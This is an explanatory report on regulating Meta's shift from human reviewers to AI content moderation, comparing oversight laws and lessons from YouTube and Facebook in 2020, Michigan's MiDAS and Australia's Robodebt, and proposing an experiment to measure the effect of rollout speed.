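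The US government has set stricter conditions for its own agencies than any of these laws sets for platforms. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before they use it. Once it is in use, they must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, maintain suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using systems that do not meet the requirements, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. The memorandum does not bind private companies that moderate their own platforms.

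### The Oversight Board's access to Meta's system

Days after Meta announced its plans in March 2026, the four co-chairs of the Oversight Board welcomed the possible benefits and said that in return Meta should collect more data on how its models perform, publish what it finds and accept independent oversight throughout the transition. They also asked technology companies to run regular audits based on actual performance, and urged Meta to show how its models behave in different cultures and conflict zones.

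The Oversight Board is using its early, confidential access to the new system to do research, which will lead to published guidance for the whole industry. In October it asked the public how language models compare with older systems, which cases should go to a person, and how best to test and audit the models. The last question suggests that there is no accepted way to test and audit them yet, even though Meta's models had reportedly taken over half of its human review requests by June.

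This access is valuable because the Board can see how the system works while Meta can still change it, and after six years of cases it knows where Meta's enforcement tends to fail. But Meta created the Board and funds it through a trust. The announcement doesn't specify what the Board could see, whether it could choose its own cases or whether Meta can limit what it publishes. Readers will need those details to judge how far to trust a favourable final report.

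| | Who pays | What they can see | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA auditor | The platform | All relevant data and premises | The audit report, minus confidential parts |
| Researcher approved by a regulator | Funders the researcher must disclose | Data needed to study systemic risks, unless the platform gets the request narrowed | The results, free of charge |
| Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | What Meta agrees to show | A report with guidance for the industry |

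The Board depends on Meta but is still willing to criticise it. In its first case on a disabled account, it criticised Meta's treatment of both the victim and the account holder. However, it often can't make Meta act. Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to the company's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), but a response can be a refusal. The Board is asking good questions, but it relies on Meta's consent for the answers. An auditor under the DSA has a legal right to the data, though it may never ask the most useful questions. It would be better to combine the two, for instance by having the Commission use its own powers to check whatever the Board reports.

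### Proof beforehand or reports afterwards

Several of these rules require some work before a platform changes its system.

| Rule | What it requires beforehand | Does it cover Meta's switch? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | A risk assessment before deploying critical functionalities | Probably |
| Online Safety Act | A new risk assessment before a significant change | Probably |
| GDPR | An impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data | Probably, at least for account bans |
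| AI Act, high-risk rules | A formal assessment that the system meets the requirements | No |
| US memorandum | Testing and an impact assessment | No, it covers only federal agencies |

The three legal requirements that probably apply to Meta all require the platform to write its own assessment. None requires it to show that the AI is at least as accurate as the reviewers, and none normally requires it to wait for a regulator's approval. A platform could record in its assessment that the AI will do worse in Hungarian, describe some measures to reduce the harm, and deploy it.

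Reports published afterwards are slower. A platform that replaced its reviewers on 1 July would not have to publish accuracy figures for the new system until the end of February, about eight months later, when the reviewers would already have found other jobs.

A legal requirement for proof has risks. A government that can approve or block a moderation system gains some influence over what people may say online, and officials could misuse it. Approval would also delay systems that are clearly better than human reviewers, whose mistakes would continue in the meantime. A narrower rule could avoid much of this by requiring the platform to publish its targets in advance, let an outside auditor draw the sample, and keep its reviewers until the auditor's results were public. The state would then have no say over the content of the platform's rules or which model enforces them.

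In March, Meta promised to wait until its models had consistently beaten its existing systems in every test. That promise is stricter than any of these laws, but no law requires Meta to prove that it has kept it before its reviewers leave.

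## What fast replacements of human judgment have shown

Meta's rollout is too recent to show how a rapid switch from people to software turns out, but the outcomes of older cases are known. In March 2020 the pandemic took most of YouTube's and Facebook's reviewers away from their desks within days. In the decade before, Michigan and Australia had used software to accuse people of owing the government money, often without an official checking the case first. All of these changes did harm, though much of it had causes other than speed.

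### YouTube and Facebook in 2020

YouTube's software normally flagged videos that might break a rule, and reviewers then cleared millions of them each quarter. When the pandemic began, YouTube announced that it would reduce staffing at some offices and let software remove some videos without human review.

According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company chose to let its software remove more videos, knowing that some of them would break no rule. Limiting enforcement to what its remaining reviewers could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. YouTube accepted lower accuracy in areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

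YouTube says total removals more than doubled, but the totals in Tubefilter (2020) show a rise of 87%. The table combines those totals with appeal figures from MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
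| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | 161,000 |

Reversal rates depend on who appeals, but users appealed almost the same share of removals in both quarters, which makes the doubling more informative. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, so the odds of winning tripled from 1:3 to 1:1. If wrongly treated users were more likely to appeal than others by the same factor in both quarters, the odds that a removal was wrong also tripled. If 5% of removals had been wrong in the first quarter, about 14% would have been wrong in the second, and wrongful removals would have risen from about 300,000 to more than 1.5 million.

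That estimate is rough because YouTube had stopped issuing strikes for videos that software removed without human review, unless it was very confident of the violation. Creators with a weak case therefore had less reason to appeal, which could raise the share of appeals that succeeded even if the software was no less accurate. Limiting strikes was still a good decision, because most mistakes removed one video and didn't count towards the creator losing the channel. By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the machines couldn't be as precise as people.

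Facebook sent its reviewers home in the same month, but the result was different. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, reports that the company acted on less self-harm content on both Facebook and Instagram, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram. The table adds figures from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) and from Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*. A dash marks a figure missing from the November announcement.

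| Posts acted on | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | – |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1 million | 479,400 | 1 million |
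| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Instagram's action on self-harm content fell by 79% and then returned to its earlier level, so the material was probably still there during the drop. The fall on Facebook is harder to interpret. Gizmodo points out that Facebook had acted on 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019, so the largest drop came in a quarter when reviewers were at work for all but the last few weeks.

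Guy Rosen, who ran Facebook's integrity work, gave reporters two explanations in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020). One was that reviewers can't look at graphic material at home with their families around them. The other was that Facebook's software extends each reviewer's decision to identical and similar posts. When a reviewer stops work, many copies the software would have caught may therefore stay up. This makes the number of reviewers a poor guide to how much enforcement depends on them.

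Facebook also had less information about its mistakes. It could not always offer appeals, and it did not calculate the prevalence of nudity or of violent and graphic content that quarter. Its staff still looked for patterns in users' complaints and restored some posts.

### Michigan's MiDAS system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to administer benefits and find fraud. The agency had good reasons to replace its old process. In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr (2024) writes that state auditors thought the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments, and that it had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years.

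Another aim was to save money. The agency planned to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff, according to Charette in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reports that the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud while it was updating the software.

A federal judge later called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, fixed sequences of rules that the agency had written. US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes how a case proceeded:

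1. The software found a discrepancy between an employer's records and a person's claim.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire and allowed 10 days for a reply online, or 14 on paper.
3. If no reply came, it found that the person had committed fraud on purpose. It reached the same finding if the person ticked certain answers, even if they also said they had not meant to mislead anyone.
4. It demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. If the person didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

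The software could not judge intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended.

Some of the discrepancies were also false. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job in February. The agency divided that by the quarter's 13 weeks and accused him of earning $723.62 a week while he was unemployed. In other cases MiDAS did not have all the evidence. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that the agency lost or corrupted when moving them from the old system, and faxed forms that MiDAS could not read.

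The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates them by who made the decision:

| | Software alone | Software, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

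The 93% error rate that is also often quoted comes from an earlier, partial review of 22,427 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017), so 85% is the better figure. The state says that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud, so the 85% doesn't represent people who owed nothing. A fair process would have asked them to repay the money without the penalty. The full set of cases involved 49,910 people, some more than once.

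The penalties ruined some people. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the accusation when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. He called the agency "probably hundreds of times", and when he reached someone, they told him he had missed the deadline to appeal. He declared bankruptcy and went without some of his diabetes treatment before a judge dismissed the charge.

Michigan stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015 and refunded more than $20 million. A further $20 million settlement, for about 3,000 people, won final approval in January 2024. It covered so few people partly because a 2019 state Supreme Court ruling had reduced the number eligible (State of Michigan, 2022). In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors because the people suing had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law (Justia, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute,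 Inc*, 2023).

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt used the same arithmetic as the accusation against Grifka, on a larger scale. Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the Department of Human Services took their yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the fortnightly average with what they had reported. If the average was higher, the person could receive a debt notice and had to prove the debt was wrong.

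In a hypothetical case, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, truthfully reports no income and receives $500 for each of the other 13 fortnights. Averaging the year's income gives $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to zero. The person appears to owe $6,500, although every payment was correct.

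The method works for people with a steady income. People who claim benefits for part of a year have usually had a change in income, so the method fails most often for the group the scheme targeted. An official who asked for payslips before raising a debt would have noticed the error. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* sums up the inquiry's main message as the need for a person in the loop, and notes that Robodebt was not technically AI.

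Lawyers had identified a more basic fault before the scheme began. In November 2014 they advised the Department of Social Services that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, there is no evidence that the department passed this advice on to the Department of Human Services at the time. In January 2015 the responsible minister was told in a brief that the law might need to change.

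The government went ahead that year. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but officials kept raising debts based on income averaging alone until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. Tribunals had meanwhile ruled against averaging in many individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. The scheme ended in 2020, after a federal court found it unlawful.

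The Australian Government's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims and accuses earlier ministers of dismissing or ignoring years of warnings. The statement comes from those ministers' political opponents, but the independent inquiry was just as harsh. It found that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and had failed in human and economic terms. Its witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The inquiry recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services.

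### Which failures came from speed

| Failure | Main cause | Would a slower rollout have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube's extra wrongful removals | Sudden loss of reviewers, and a choice to accept more mistakes | Mostly, but the pandemic left no time |
| Less action on self-harm on Instagram | Sudden loss of reviewers | Mostly, but the pandemic left no time |
| MiDAS treating silence as fraud | A bad rule | Only if somebody had checked the early findings and acted |
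| MiDAS losing evidence | Faulty transfer of records | Probably, if the agency had first tested it on settled cases |
| Michigan cutting its fraud investigators | A savings target | No, because they would have left later |
| Robodebt's false debts | An unlawful and inaccurate formula | No |

Michigan's 44% reversal rate for fraud cases with an investigator is the best evidence that involving people would not have been enough to fix MiDAS. Staff who decided these cases used the same logic trees as the software, so they too could find fraud because someone hadn't answered a questionnaire. Investigators may have prevented some mistakes, since the reversal rate was 85% without one. But the state didn't assign cases to them at random, so the 41-point gap could also reflect investigators getting easier cases.

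One of Michigan's contractors had given the state better advice, recommending that the software only propose decisions and that an examiner review each one. But the contractor had also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, and recommended spreading income evenly when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. An examiner under pressure to find more fraud might have approved many of the same accusations.

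Robodebt is the strongest evidence against blaming speed when replacements of human judgment fail. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports that the scheme started as a pilot and grew through later budgets. This nominally staged rollout failed to protect anyone because no stage depended on the debts being accurate or lawful.

### Three ways speed could cause harm

One argument against fast automation is that a platform can automate cases faster than its staff can label the samples needed to measure the results. Facebook also lost some of its measurements when it relied most on software. In Michigan, however, evidence of a problem came early enough to have prevented most of the harm. On 29 April 2014, seven months after the launch, an administrative judge threw out a fraud finding and blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS. The automated findings continued for another 15 months. If they came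 at a steady rate, about 27,000 of the 40,195 automated findings came after that ruling.

Other judges soon reported similar faults, which suggested that the first ruling was not an isolated case. The agency called the system a success, even though its own statistics contained a warning. The number of people suspected of fraud had risen fivefold, which could mean either that the old system had missed a great deal of fraud or that the new one was wrongly flagging people. Checking a random sample of a few hundred cases would have settled the question.

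Fast automation can also remove the people who would notice mistakes. That may have happened in Michigan, where about 90% of the 260,000 calls to the agency in one month of 2014 went unanswered. But some of the remaining staff knew of mistakes. At the hearing in April 2014, the agency's representative conceded that the claimant had committed no fraud, and Charette reports that the agency defended MiDAS against internal warnings. In Australia, public servants, victims and legal experts all raised concerns, but such warnings achieve little if nobody with the power to stop the system has to listen to them.

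A company can recover more easily if it has kept its staff. YouTube could bring reviewers back within about six months because it had sent them home rather than dismissing them. At Facebook, full-time employees who normally trained and managed reviewers took over more of the urgent cases. A company that has ended its contracts with reviewers has neither option.

Finally, an organisation that has already counted on the savings from automation will find it hard to stop, and both governments were in this position. Michigan's plan depended on cutting a third of the agency's staff, and fraud penalties raised the agency's funds from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. Robodebt was a budget measure from the start. Each false accusation added to the apparent benefits, so errors made these systems look better in the accounts. A platform earns nothing directly from wrongful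 removals, but it saves money as soon as it dismisses reviewers, while the resulting mistakes may take months to measure.

Budget pressure also makes it harder to attribute failures to speed, because a manager with a savings target has reason both to hurry and to ignore bad news. Fast rollouts would then go wrong more often than slow ones even if haste itself did no harm. Meta's reported target of automating nine in ten tasks for some content by the end of 2026 creates both incentives.

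Speed did affect how many people each fault reached before anyone could respond. Michigan's system made roughly 1,800 automated findings a month, and how long this continued depended on whether officials were willing to stop it.

### Rollouts that went better

Facebook's automation of hate-speech enforcement is a more encouraging case. The company expanded it a few languages at a time, working on Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian in early 2020 and improving it further in English, Spanish and Burmese the next quarter. It kept reviewers to measure and adjust the software. Rosen told reporters that "you can't let the technology just sort of go entirely on its own".

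In late 2020 Facebook first published the prevalence of hate speech, which was 0.10–0.11% of views. In 2021 it announced that this had fallen by almost half. Prevalence is a better measure of success than the number of removals.

The case only partly supports going slowly. The number of hate-speech posts that Facebook acted on more than doubled in one quarter, during an emergency, so the expansion was gradual by language but fast in volume. Facebook measured the results itself and did not publish how many of the removals were wrong. Appeals, which might have given some indication, were limited in the same quarter. YouTube's figures from those months show how many mistakes a sudden increase in removals can cause.

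Pinterest was more cautious with its labelling model, but it uses that model only to measure violations, not to punish anyone. The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County is a closer comparison to MiDAS because its software also made errors, giving some families wrong scores. Staff there had the authority to overrule the scores and caught some of the errors.

These cases suggest that independent checks and staff with authority matter more than the speed of replacement, but the cases are too few and too different to show how much each safeguard contributed.

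### The case for moving quickly

Delay can also do serious harm. If YouTube had enforced only what its remaining reviewers could check, it would have avoided many wrongful removals but left up more videos promoting violence. Instagram removed about a million fewer self-harm posts in a quarter because its software could not do enough of the reviewers' work. If better software had been ready, a fast switch to it would probably have protected people.

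Michigan later had the opposite problem. During the pandemic, the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS to process unemployment claims faster, according to Bridge Michigan. Steve Gray, the director at the time, had helped people accused by MiDAS when he ran a university law clinic. Auditors later criticised the weak controls, but Gray's decision was understandable because every extra check would have delayed payments to people with no other income.

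The old process may also be worse than the new one, in which case waiting prolongs its mistakes. Michigan's previous system was 30 years old and had let penalties go uncollected. Even after the agency stopped making automated fraud findings, judges reversed or changed 41% of its decisions that reached them in the year to September 2016. This is not an overall error rate, because it covers only decisions that reached a judge, but it gives little reason to think that human decisions were reliable.

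Well-known failures are also a biased sample. Undark reports that nearly half of US states have modernised their unemployment systems and that many of the changes made it easier to file claims. Few people outside those states will have heard of these changes. In an invented example, 10 of 100 fast rollouts fail and so do 10 of 100 slow ones, so speed makes no difference. If journalists report eight of the fast failures and two of the slow ones, 80% of the failures the public hears about will be from fast rollouts.

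Mistakes that benefit people may never become news. Charette describes software at the US veterans' agency that significantly overestimated disability benefits. Staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million assessments. Neither an overpaid veteran nor a user whose abusive post stays up has much reason to complain. A collection of scandals will therefore include many false accusations and few missed violations.

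### A comparison that would isolate speed

The pandemic came closest to a natural experiment because companies did not choose when to automate, so the ones that hurried were not only the careless ones. But they lost reviewers, appeals and measurements at the same time, so researchers can't separate the effect of automating quickly from the effect of losing staff.

A platform could separate them by experiment. It would take forty combinations of language and policy and assign them at random to four groups:

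| | Reviewers stay to check decisions | Reviewers move to other work |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation in two weeks | 10 combinations | 10 combinations |
| Full automation over six months | 10 combinations | 10 combinations |

Every group would use the same model, rules and thresholds, and end with the same share of automated cases. A separate team would measure errors in all four groups, so the results would not depend on which reviewers had stayed. People would still decide cases involving threats to life or account bans in every group.

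The platform would count wrongful removals and missed violations in every group for a full year from the same first day, weight them by severity, and record how long each fault lasted. The shared start date is essential because the count then includes mistakes that reviewers make in the slower groups before the AI is in use. Comparing only the finished systems would leave out those mistakes.

With 20 combinations automated quickly and 20 slowly, the smallest difference that the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting is about

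(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.89

standard deviations of the error measure. Only a large effect would show up, though adjusting for each combination's earlier error rate would help, and so would combining results from several platforms. A year without a serious fault would also make slow deployment look like pure delay, since its main benefit is to limit the damage when something breaks. The platform could plant known faults in recorded decisions that never reach users, and measure how quickly each group found them.

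Researchers could use existing government records to compare how quickly US states that modernised their unemployment systems automated fraud findings, how many investigators each state cut beforehand and how many findings it later reversed. They would have to include states that nobody sued and freshly review a random sample of findings in each state, because the people MiDAS harmed most were often those who never learned that they could appeal.
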